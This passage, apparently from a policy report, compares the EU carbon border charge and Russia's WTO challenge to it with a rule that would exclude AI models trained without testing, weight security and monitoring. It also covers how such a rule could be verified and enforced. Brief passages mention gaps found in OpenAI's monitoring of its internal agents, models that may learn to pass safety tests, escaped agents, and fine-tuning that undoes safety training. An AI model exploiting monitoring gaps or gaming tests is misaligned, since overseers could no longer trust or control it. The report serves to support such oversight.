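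The charge may also conflict with the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I. It is lower on steel from a country with a carbon tax than on identical steel from a country that has reduced emissions by regulation, because the importer can deduct only a carbon price. The default emissions values used when verified data are missing also differ by country, so two identical coils can face different charges. The EU would say that the charge depends on emissions and carbon payments, not on nationality as such.

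If the EU loses on any of these points, it can turn to the general exceptions in Article XX. The palm oil panels accepted that the EU may act against emissions abroad, and European producers face a carbon price too, which helps with the exception for natural resources. Supporters also present CBAM as a way to ensure fair competition, which helps less because Article XX does not list that aim. Under the chapeau, the EU would probably have to explain why it gives no credit for foreign policies that cut emissions without a carbon price.

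### Russia's complaint

These questions are now before a WTO panel. Russia requested consultations with the EU on 12 May 2025 in case DS639, according to the Climate Litigation Database. S&P Global's *Russia targets EU carbon policies in WTO showdown* (2025) calls the case the first formal WTO challenge to CBAM. Russia said the EU had created "highly trade-restrictive and discriminatory mechanisms" and was using climate policy as a pretext.

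Russia is challenging nearly every part of the EU carbon border charge at the WTO. Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia brings WTO claims against CBAM and other countries express serious concerns* lists challenges to the reporting duties, the method for calculating emissions, the default values, the verification requirements and the gradual phase-out of free allowances. Russia relies on the GATT and on the WTO agreements on subsidies and import licensing.

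Russia's subsidy claim concerns the EU's free allowances. Garg (2026), in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, explains that the EU gives them to sectors at risk of carbon leakage, which it identifies partly by how much each sector trades with the rest of the world. Exports count towards that figure, so Russia argues that the allowances are export subsidies, which WTO rules prohibit outright. This claim looks difficult to win because imports count too, and a company in a qualifying sector can receive allowances even if it exports nothing.

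The EU declined consultations, arguing that they could not succeed while Russia was at war with Ukraine. Russia asked for a panel in July 2026, and the EU used its right to object once. The second request succeeded automatically on 25 September, as dpa-AFX's *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln* (2026) explains. Thailand and 17 other WTO members reserved the right to take part as third parties, according to bangkokbiznews' *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (2026).

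The EU has said little publicly about the legal details. In July it told other WTO members that CBAM is an environmental measure designed to be even-handed and comply with WTO rules, but declined to elaborate on an agenda item that Russia had requested. EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026) reports that the EU will take part in the proceedings but deal only with the panel, not with Russia.

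The panel might never decide whether CBAM is lawful. In its July statement, published by EEAS, the EU said it had suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its essential security interests. If it raised this as a formal defence and the panel accepted it, the EU could win without a ruling on carbon charges. But the EU has also said it has a strong interest in an objective assessment of CBAM, so it may prefer to defend the charge itself. A ruling on the charge would be much more useful to other governments.

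As of early December 2026, the panel has not issued its report. Its work could take a long time, and the losing side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members. The United States has blocked appointments to it 100 times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026) reports that the United States has also opened its own inquiry into CBAM.

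### Why unsafe training has no price per tonne

CBAM works, to the extent that it does, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a factory releases it. Officials can therefore add the emissions from an ore plant in one country to those from a mill in another and charge for the total at a price taken from the market for emissions allowances.

No such unit exists for the conduct that the example rule covers. Developers can count the hours they spent testing a model or the intrusions they detected, but neither figure measures how dangerous their work was. An official might copy CBAM by charging for the number of operations used in training, which is easy to express, but this would tax a model's size regardless of how careful its developer was.

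Even if officials scored each precaution, adding up the scores would be misleading. An average accurately describes the emissions of a steel mill that buys half its iron from a clean supplier and half from a dirty one. But if a developer guards one copy of its model well and leaves another on an open server, a thief can take the second copy, and neither the security around the first nor excellent tests make up for that.

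A charge is also a poor response to the danger of a single serious failure. A government could charge for the expected damage from a careless training run, but its estimate would depend almost entirely on the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the catastrophe happened, the charge would not have prevented it, and the revenue might cover only a tiny part of the losses.

A charge might be reasonable for less serious failures. If a developer's agents keep disrupting other companies' websites, for example, people can estimate and repair the damage. A fee for late or incomplete incident reports would also be practical. But these charges are closer to ordinary fines, and a government could impose them without imitating CBAM.

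Carbon accounting is complicated even though it uses a single unit. Some mills make steel from iron produced with natural gas, which is cleaner than using a blast furnace but usually dirtier than melting scrap. In its 2025 regulation, the European Commission noted that under the existing benchmark, importers of gas-based steel would have deducted more than its total emissions and paid nothing, while importers of cleaner scrap-based steel would have paid something. The Commission created a separate benchmark so that the dirtier steel would face the higher charge.

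In July 2026 the Commission had to correct its tables of default values. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026) records that missing or incorrect entries had made it impossible to calculate the deduction for free allowances correctly. If experienced officials can make such mistakes with steel, a points system for AI safety would probably contain much worse ones.

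### What an AI regulator could copy

The default value is the most useful idea to copy, because it lets a regulator act on missing information without accusing anyone of lying. An importing country could presume that a developer's security is weak until an audit shows otherwise. The example rule already does this in its harshest form, since a developer that proves nothing gets no access. Excluding such developers avoids one weakness of CBAM, which is that a very dirty mill can gain by withholding its data and being charged at the default value.

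A milder rule could set several levels of market access. A developer with proof of testing but no security audit might be allowed to serve a limited number of business customers while it arranged one. This would restrict trade less than a complete ban, which would help the importing country argue that its rule is necessary. It would also follow CBAM's practice of combining verified data with default values, so that a developer's other documents still count when one is missing.

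The country should not copy default values that vary by country of origin. For steel, a national average at least summarises measurements of real plants. Even so, EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* reports that some companies in the industry call the defaults "illogical" or "unrepresentative". No comparable data would support a presumption that developers from a particular country are careless. It would be safer to presume the same of every developer, including domestic ones, and let each rebut it.

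A foreign developer may refuse to show its training records to another government but agree to show them to an accredited, independent verifier that reports only whether the developer meets the standard. Trager and colleagues want a domestic regulator to play this role, but a private firm could do it even if the developer's government did not want to cooperate. The importing country would still need to decide who accredits the verifiers and what happens if one is dishonest or incompetent.

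CBAM had a considerable advantage because the EU could extend an existing profession of emissions verifiers to foreign plants. European plants have needed verified emissions reports since emissions trading began in 2005. A verifier can also check a mill's declared emissions against the coal it bought and the steel it sold, whereas few such physical checks exist for a claim that staff monitored a model properly.

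Market access rules for AI could also give credit for foreign rules, but in a different form. CBAM deducts the carbon price a producer has already paid abroad, so officials mainly have to establish the amount. For AI, they would have to judge whether a foreign requirement is comparable in effectiveness to their own, and ask only for what it left out. This takes more judgement than subtracting a carbon tax, but it avoids the criticism that CBAM ignores effective policies that aren't taxes.

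From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers reported emissions under the EU's carbon border charge without paying it, which gave them practice and gave officials data. An AI regulator could similarly collect evidence from developers for a year or two before refusing any model, and use it to set a threshold it could defend. But the EU's final rules came very late. EY's *European Commission publishes provisional Implementing Acts and their Annexes regarding CBAM* (2025) counts 11 legislative acts and 13 supporting documents released on 17 December 2025, two weeks before they were due to apply. A steel importer could fall back on default values, but a developer would have no such alternative if it learned two weeks before release that it should have tested its model during training.

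### When producers send only their clean output

A foreign producer can reduce its CBAM charge without reducing its emissions. Suppose a company has a blast furnace like the one in the earlier example and a second plant that melts scrap, emitting 0.3 tonnes per tonne of coil. Each plant makes a million tonnes of coil a year, and the company sells the blast furnace's coil to Europe and the scrap-based coil at home. If it swaps the two destinations, the charge falls from about €55 to €19 a tonne, saving its European customers roughly €36 million a year. Total emissions stay at 2.3 million tonnes a year.

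EU rules make such swaps harder within a single plant, because the producer calculates emissions at plant level and cannot assign its cleanest tonnes to Europe. If a mill buys the same raw material from several plants, it normally has to use a weighted average when calculating the deduction for free allowances, unless it can show which supplier's material went into the product. These rules do not stop a company with two plants from sending the cleaner plant's output to Europe. Few reliable figures exist so far on how much output producers have redirected, and the first annual declarations are not due until 2027.

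Mayer Brown's *European Commission issues CBAM operational rules* reports that in December 2025 the Commission proposed further measures against circumvention and an extension of CBAM to products made from the goods it already covers. Swapping customers is hard to forbid, though, because the company has lied to no one and has sold Europe the clean steel that CBAM is supposed to encourage.

AI developers could do something similar by offering a carefully trained model in the importing country and a carelessly trained one elsewhere. How much this matters depends on which danger the rule is meant to address. If the importing country fears that a model will help its own residents make a weapon, keeping the carelessly trained model out of its market achieves much of the country's aim. But if it fears theft or escaped agents, the rule fails because the careless project continues in the same laboratory.

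Developers have less reason than steelmakers to divide their output in this way. A tonne of clean steel sold in Europe cannot also be sold elsewhere, but a developer that has paid for a careful training run can sell the same model in every market. The more likely form of diversion is to sell the carefully trained model everywhere and keep a more capable, less carefully handled one for the developer's own research.

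The developer could also use its carelessly developed model to make the compliant one. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model could fall below the example rule's threshold of 10^26 operations, or pass every test, even though the developer had never secured the large one. CBAM deals with the equivalent problem in steel by counting the emissions from a product's inputs and from the inputs to those inputs. An AI rule could likewise require evidence about any large model that the developer used to train the one on sale.

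An importing country that wanted its rule to cover models that stay in the laboratory and contribute nothing to the product would have to judge all of a developer's major projects before admitting any of its models. This would prevent most diversion, but the country would also be refusing carefully trained models because of something else the company did. A complainant would cite the American refusal of shrimp caught with turtle excluder devices in countries the United States had not certified. The importing country could answer that a developer controls its other projects, while a shrimp crew does not control its government.

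## Checking how a model was trained and keeping excluded models out

An official applying the example rule must decide whether a developer's evidence is good enough, and must keep the model out if it isn't. The importing country has no inspectors in foreign laboratories, so most of the evidence will come from the developer or from people the developer has let in.

### Proving that tests took place during training

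The easiest evidence to obtain is the developer's own account, but it may be inadequate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has compared several of Anthropic's risk reports with internal information. METR (2026) examined the company's February 2026 argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Other evidence, including METR's own tests, was mainly what persuaded it, and it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the risk report. An official who had only the developer's documents might therefore refuse a model that should have been approved.

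Documents can also make things look better than they are. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An importing country should ask for the version the company's managers use.

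Even an honest document may not establish much. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders could check. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and good scores may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on the tests. A rule that only requires "testing" would let developers choose easy tests, so the regulator has to specify what the tests should cover.

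A developer can prove when it tested a model more easily than how well it tested it. During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. For each checkpoint it tests, it could compute a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and lodge it with an outside body the same day. An approved laboratory could later confirm that the stored checkpoint matches the fingerprint and repeat the tests. This requires no new technology, though the developer must store very large files.

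The official would still have to trust that these checkpoints came from the training run that produced the model on sale. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check this. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were training, and the developer would keep the data and settings it used. Inspectors would then rerun short stretches of training to see whether one checkpoint leads to the next. The match would only be approximate, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. The inspectors would also need access to valuable secrets.

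A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that exposure by proving to the inspector how the model was trained without revealing the data or the weights. But it requires an enormous amount of extra computing. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* that their system took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. The largest language models have many thousands of times more parameters and take a great many steps to train.

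Chips could also produce signed records of the computations they have run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) recommends this "attestation" but treats it as a system that governments and manufacturers still have to build. Older chips lack the necessary features, and the system would have to work at scale without becoming a tool for surveillance. For now, an importing country could reward such proof but could not reasonably require it.

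### Checking the size of the training run

The official also needs to know whether a model crosses the threshold of 10^26 operations. The official can determine this fairly well from records of computing use, because there are two ways to estimate the total.

One uses the hardware:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a developer used 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% of capacity. Together they performed 8 × 10^18 operations per second, and would need about 145 days to reach the threshold. The other estimate uses the model's design:

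operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of text fragments processed

A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 33 trillion fragments, comes to 9.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold. If the two estimates differ widely, the official has good reason to ask questions. Bills from a cloud company or an electricity supplier can help, since they come from someone other than the developer. The second formula works less well for later stages of training, in which a model often learns from material it generates itself.

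Computing records show how much work the chips did, but not necessarily what the work was for. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### Proving that the weights were secure

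Security is probably the easiest part of the example rule to audit, because companies already pay outsiders to examine their computer systems. A 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and set out five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. An importing country could require one of these levels and accept an approved auditor's report as evidence. The auditor could check who has access to the weights, try to break in, and test how quickly someone could copy a large file out of the building.

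Such an audit describes the defences during a particular period, but the weights are at risk for as long as they exist, so the auditor would have to return. The absence of known thefts is weak evidence by itself, since a skilled thief may leave no trace. The official should also avoid collecting the full reports, because a foreign ministry's archive of unrepaired weaknesses would be an excellent target for thieves. The auditor would only need to certify the level of security reached, much as carbon verifiers certify a steel mill's emissions.

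### Proving that someone monitors internal use

A developer can show that it has a monitoring system more easily than it can show that the system catches misbehaviour and that staff act on the alerts. The most convincing evidence is a test by outsiders. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to 21 July 2026. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its working systems, but METR had not verified this. A description of the monitoring system would probably not have revealed these vulnerabilities.

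Employees are another source, since they know whether anyone reads the alerts. The European Commission opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act in November 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53 protects certain employees of large developers who report catastrophic dangers. An importing country could open its own channel. It could not stop a foreign company from firing an informant, but it could treat retaliation as a reason to refuse the company's models. Whistleblowers are most useful for exposing false evidence. A lack of reports proves little, because employees may be afraid to report or may not know the channel exists.

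Trager and colleagues argued that inspection by the developer's home government would solve many of these problems, but the US federal government is not offering it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to test them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. The accord created no new legal duties, and Trump said that AI firms should police themselves.

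An importing country therefore cannot rely on an American certificate. But the accord weakens one likely objection to the example rule. Companies that have publicly promised outside audits can hardly argue that such audits are impossible, though they may still argue about who sees the results.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's autumn 2026 assessment at Anthropic is a good test of that question because METR needed the kind of access that a verifier under the example rule would need. METR examined how much AI had accelerated the company's research and did not certify its safety practices.

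METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models, though Brinsa notes that METR did not request or receive access to try those models itself.

METR could publish its main conclusions. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR could also publish part of the statistical analysis, in which test scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

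Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that was not already public. The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers knew roughly where the gaps were but still had to trust METR's judgement.

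On 27 November, the British House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that confidentiality justified not publishing the material but did not justify withholding it from a committee, and asked for a private copy by 11 December. The importing country would be making a similar request, but it could refuse market access if the company declined.

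METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its social ties to AI companies would disqualify a financial auditor, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators, get their authority from the law.

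Gyges is right that the arrangement lacks authority, but his suspicion that it is a way to evade oversight fits less well with METR's record. METR has publicly called one of Anthropic's risk reports inadequate and disputed part of another. An importing country could supply the missing authority by approving the evaluator, requiring the developer to let the evaluator show officials the redacted evidence in confidence, and suspending the developer's approval if the developer ended the evaluator's access. It would be better for the country to ask for results and logs than for programs, because the source-code clauses in some trade agreements may protect programs.

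### The American presumption about goods from Xinjiang

US customs officers face a similar problem with forced labour in the Xinjiang region of China, where they cannot freely inspect farms and factories. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, deals with this by putting the burden of proof on importers. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, US authorities presume that goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by certain named entities, involve forced labour, and bar them. To get goods admitted, an importer must show either that they have no connection to Xinjiang or the named entities, or, by clear and convincing evidence, that they were made without forced labour.

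The presumption applies throughout the supply chain. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another law firm, warns that officers may detain goods made in a second country if any material used at any stage came from Xinjiang. For example, they could detain a shirt sewn in Vietnam from Xinjiang cotton.

CBP, the US customs agency, publishes running totals of the shipments it has stopped, released and refused. By January 2026, it had reviewed more than 18,000 shipments worth $3.81 billion (Miller, 2026, *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard*). According to figures relayed by Certainty Software, a compliance vendor, officers held 16,755 shipments from June 2022 to July 2025 and refused 10,274 of them, or about 61%.

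Importers seem to be finding it harder to get their goods released. In an early count by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, officers had released 37.7% of the 4,269 shipments stopped so far. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that officers stopped about 7,325 shipments in fiscal 2025 and ultimately released about 6.5%. The figures do not distinguish importers that disproved forced labour from those that showed the law did not apply to their goods.

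Later totals are not directly comparable with the older figures, probably because CBP changed its counting method. Holland & Knight (2026) counts 17,651 detained shipments from the start of fiscal 2025 to April 2026. Sourcemap's *CBP Revamps Forced Labor Dashboard for 2026, Signaling Increased Focus on Enforcement* (2026) reports that the agency now counts each import transaction as a shipment.

We cannot tell from a low release rate how many of the refused goods involved forced labour. Some importers may have had goods made without it but lacked the records to prove it. The same would happen under an AI rule, because under the presumption missing evidence carries the same penalty as bad conduct.

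The example rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the American experience gives some idea of how suppliers would fare. Large laboratories that keep detailed logs would have a reasonable chance of meeting that burden. A company that builds on someone else's model, such as the Indian translation company in the earlier example, might have almost none. A developer also cannot cheaply repeat a finished training run, whereas a clothing company can buy its next batch of cotton elsewhere. Without a transition period for existing models, the country would mostly be excluding developers for lacking records that no one had asked them to keep.

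There would also be far fewer cases, since only a few companies train models above 10^26 operations, while customs officers deal with thousands of shipments a year. Officials could study each application carefully, and they should, because one mistaken refusal could cut off millions of users. They should probably also accept less than clear and convincing evidence on monitoring, because even an honest developer may struggle to prove that its staff missed nothing.

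### Blocking an online service: what happened with DeepSeek

A country has to keep out any model that fails its checks. The restrictions on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, show how governments have gone about this. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 through a website, a phone app and a service for programmers, and as downloadable weights. Critics were mainly concerned about privacy and government secrets, and none of the restrictions described here depended on how the company had tested or guarded its model.

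Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy.

DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025, but people could still use the website or the app if they already had it. The app returned on 28 April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. In Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked the company to comply or withdraw, and in June reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic took the simpler course of banning DeepSeek from government devices or public bodies.

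A supplier that wants to stay in a market may respond quickly, as DeepSeek did in South Korea, but rewriting a privacy policy is much easier than retraining a model. If a supplier denies that the law applies to it, officials have to work through companies that do have a presence in the country, such as app stores, payment companies and internet providers.

Some people will also get around a block on an excluded service, whatever the government does. Even employers, who control their own networks, cannot fully prevent this. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that staff at their organisations were using prohibited AI tools.

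How much gaps in the block matter depends on the rule's purpose. A block that removes nine-tenths of careless developers' sales in the country achieves most of its aim if the aim is to stop paying them. The same block may achieve very little if the country fears that one resident will use the model to make a weapon, because that person has the strongest reason to get around it. If an official justifies the rule by the danger of misuse, a complainant will probably raise this weakness at the WTO.

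### App stores and cloud hosts

Apple and Google control most phone downloads, so a government can keep an app off nearly every new phone by persuading those two companies. But the app is only one way to reach a model. By the end of January 2025, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 to their cloud customers from their own data centres. Hosting it there largely resolved the worry about sending personal data to China. Under the example rule, the hosting location would make no difference, because these are the same weights that DeepSeek trained.

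The rule should bind anyone who offers an excluded model to users in the country, including hosts that had no part in training it. Large hosts are the easiest companies in this field to supervise because they have local offices and customers, know which models they sell, and can withdraw one quickly. Without a published list of qualified models, though, cautious hosts might drop every model whose status is unclear.

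The rule will be harder to enforce against smaller hosts abroad, and some will ignore it. Regulators can still hold local businesses accountable for buying from these hosts. A bank's regulator, for instance, can ask which models the bank uses.

### Weights that people have already downloaded

An open-weight model is much harder to exclude, because anyone with a copy can pass it on. Gomes notes that Hugging Face, the main public library of models, held more than two million by 2025. He adds that people can run smaller versions on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can monitor them. He doubts that one country acting alone can contain such models.

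A government can still stop companies from selling services built on an excluded model, keep public bodies from using it and require large model libraries to restrict access from within the country. But it could find private copies only by searching people's computers, which would be grossly disproportionate for a rule about a foreign laboratory's record-keeping.

Gomes thinks restrictions without a supervised alternative could make matters worse by moving people from services that can be audited to ones that can't. His evidence is mostly indirect. It includes the Gartner survey and an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted chips, but neither measures what happens when a country bans an open-weight model. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and his remedy is fairly cheap. If residents can use a capable, approved model through an inexpensive monitored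 service, fewer have a reason to look elsewhere.

Open-weight models can also compete with closed ones. Gomes notes that DeepSeek presented R1 as a rival to the leading closed models at a fraction of the cost, even though export restrictions limited its access to hardware. If a country blocks a dangerous closed model but cannot control open ones, a determined resident may only have to wait for an open model with similar capabilities.

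The most capable of these models usually need far more memory than a home computer has, so most people use them through a hosting company. This makes them somewhat easier for officials to control. The small versions that run on a laptop are the hardest to control, but they are also less capable.

### Models inside cars and other products

Customs officers can hold a car at the port, but they cannot tell by looking at it which AI model runs its voice assistant, so they would need a declaration from the manufacturer. The United States already requires declarations under a rule on internet-connected cars adopted in January 2025. The rule bars certain software linked to China or Russia, starting with cars of model year 2027, and manufacturers and importers must declare that they comply. To do so, a carmaker has to find out who supplied the software, which is much easier than finding out how a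 supplier trained a model.

A declaration at the border can also go out of date, because manufacturers update a car's software after selling it. The duty to declare would have to last as long as the manufacturer supplies updates, with spot checks and penalties for false statements. A published list of qualified models would help here too, since the carmaker could choose from it without collecting training records.

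Carmakers can probably adapt voice assistants to such a rule, because they already vary them by market. BMW announced in April 2025 that it would use DeepSeek in new cars in China. Software that helps to steer or brake is harder to replace, because the manufacturer has tested it together with the rest of the car. Excluding such a model may mean excluding the car until the manufacturer repeats those tests. If the car relies on a remote model, the official can treat it as an online service, but should consider what happens to drivers when the service stops.

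### Models derived from an excluded one

When DeepSeek released R1, it also published six smaller models, which it had made by further training existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on R1's outputs. Regulators who exclude R1 would have to decide whether to exclude the Llama-based models too, since their weights began at Meta but they learned much of their reasoning from DeepSeek. They would face a similar decision about the modified version of R1 that Perplexity, an American search company, released in February 2025.

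The rule should depend partly on what officials can detect. A modified copy such as Perplexity's keeps most of the original's weights, so an analyst who has both sets can often link the two. A model trained only on another's outputs may share none of its weights, so officials would have to rely on the developer's records or on suspicious similarities between the two models' answers. Gomes lists watermarks, model fingerprints and registries of model origins as possible aids.

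An approach based on the Xinjiang law would trace an excluded model through every later stage. There are millions of public models, many adapted from others, so this would create an unmanageable number of cases. It would be more practical to exclude modified copies outright and require companies to disclose any large model whose outputs they used to train a product they sell. The disclosure duty would not cover hobbyists, but they serve few users.

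Modification also causes trouble when the original model has qualified. Gomes cites research showing that a handful of training examples, costing almost nothing, can undo a model's safety training. He also points out that under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, so the most dangerous changes can be too small to trigger those duties. The original developer's evidence about security and monitoring still applies to the modified copy, but the original test results may not. A company that offers the copy to users should therefore have to repeat the tests for dangerous capabilities, however little computing power the modification took.

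## Whether exclusion would change how models are developed, and what it would cost

An importing country's rule could be lawful and competently enforced without changing how foreign laboratories work. For the example rule to make training safer, access to the market must be worth more to the developer than the cost of complying. The developer must also be unable to serve that market with a separate model, and it must apply its new precautions to all of its training, including the training of models it never sells there.

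### How much one market is worth

The leading American developers earn much of their money at home. Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, reported that American customers provided 51% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Europe, the Middle East and Africa together provided 27%, Asia-Pacific 16%, and Canada and Latin America 6%. About two-thirds of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so these shares are only a rough guide to demand for AI models.

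Anthropic sells little except access to its models. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (Eastmoney, 2026), a Chinese news item on the company's share-sale filing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives total revenue for that year as $4.585 billion, so all other countries together paid about $1.5 billion. Few of those countries can have accounted for more than a few percent of its sales.

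A country's user count can overstate how much money a developer would lose by leaving it, because many users may not pay. India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, but OpenAI's managing director there described the difficulty of turning them into paying subscribers (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026).

### A developer's choice in numbers

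Suppose a developer earns $40 billion in revenue a year worldwide and keeps half of any extra revenue after paying to serve the customers. Complying with the example rule in all its training costs $400 million a year. Security, tests and monitoring cost $300 million. The other $100 million is profit lost because the tests delay the year's main release by two weeks. The new model would have brought in an extra $5.2 billion in revenue over a full year.

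These figures are invented, but the revenue is realistic. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts that company's revenue at $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

If the only alternative is to leave the market, the developer gains by complying when:

market's share of revenue × $40 billion × 0.5 > $400 million

The market must therefore provide more than 2% of the developer's revenue. But the developer could instead train a separate, compliant model for that market. This would cost $1.15 billion a year and keep only 80% of the sales there, because the model would be somewhat worse. The developer could also offer only small models there, which the rule exempts. Assume that this costs nothing extra and keeps half the sales.

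The table shows the yearly gain from each option, in millions of dollars, compared with leaving the market.

| Option | Country with 1% of revenue | Market with 20% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Comply in all training | 200 − 400 = −200 | 4,000 − 400 = 3,600 |
| Train a separate, compliant model | 160 − 1,150 = −990 | 3,200 − 1,150 = 2,050 |
| Offer only exempt small models | 100 | 2,000 |

The developer complies for the large market. The small country gets the small models, and nothing changes in the laboratory.

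The exemption weakens the rule because a developer that refuses to comply loses only half its sales in the country. The country must therefore account for 4% of the developer's revenue, rather than 2%, before the developer would comply. A threshold meant to spare small developers also makes it easier for large ones to refuse.

A small country can do better by asking for what a large market already requires. If the EU has already made the developer spend $300 million of the $400 million, the small country's rule adds only $100 million, and the necessary share falls to 1% even with the exemption. A country that invents its own tests gives up this advantage.

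The calculation leaves out bargaining. A developer might refuse a small country's demands to discourage other countries from making similar ones, or comply because it expects other countries to make them anyway. The cost of compliance is also very uncertain. If monitoring noticeably slowed the developer's own research, $400 million would be far too low.

### Do companies adapt or stay away?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread when companies follow them worldwide. She expects this when, among other conditions, a company cannot afford to leave the European market and would find it expensive to treat that market separately. In 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI and thought parts of the planned AI Act were likely to have this effect.

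Companies have sometimes applied EU rules worldwide and sometimes only where required. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights under it to customers worldwide. Facebook instead changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which put them beyond the law's reach.

The best evidence on AI models comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The study covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies released 11% of these later in the EU than in the United States, or withheld them from the EU; the figure for the UK was 7%. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the chief obstacle, particularly where companies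 had trained on personal data.

Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, more than any of the others. Axios' *Tech giants up ante by withholding products from EU* (2024) reports that in July 2024 Meta decided not to release a new multimodal model (one that handles images or sound as well as text) there, a month after Apple made a similar decision. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* adds that Meta later released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and that its chatbots reached the EU 18 months after the United States.

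Companies will sometimes give up part of a rich market, at least for a while, when its rules affect how they train models. But this has become less common. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in the EU or UK. GovAI suggests that companies had built better compliance departments and that regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

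This is weaker support for the Brussels effect than it looks, because GovAI recorded only when models arrived. Arrival dates do not show whether a developer had changed its training worldwide, adjusted the product for Europe or waited for clearer advice. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the relevant duties. No comparable record exists of how developers respond when a country refuses a model for poor security or missing tests.

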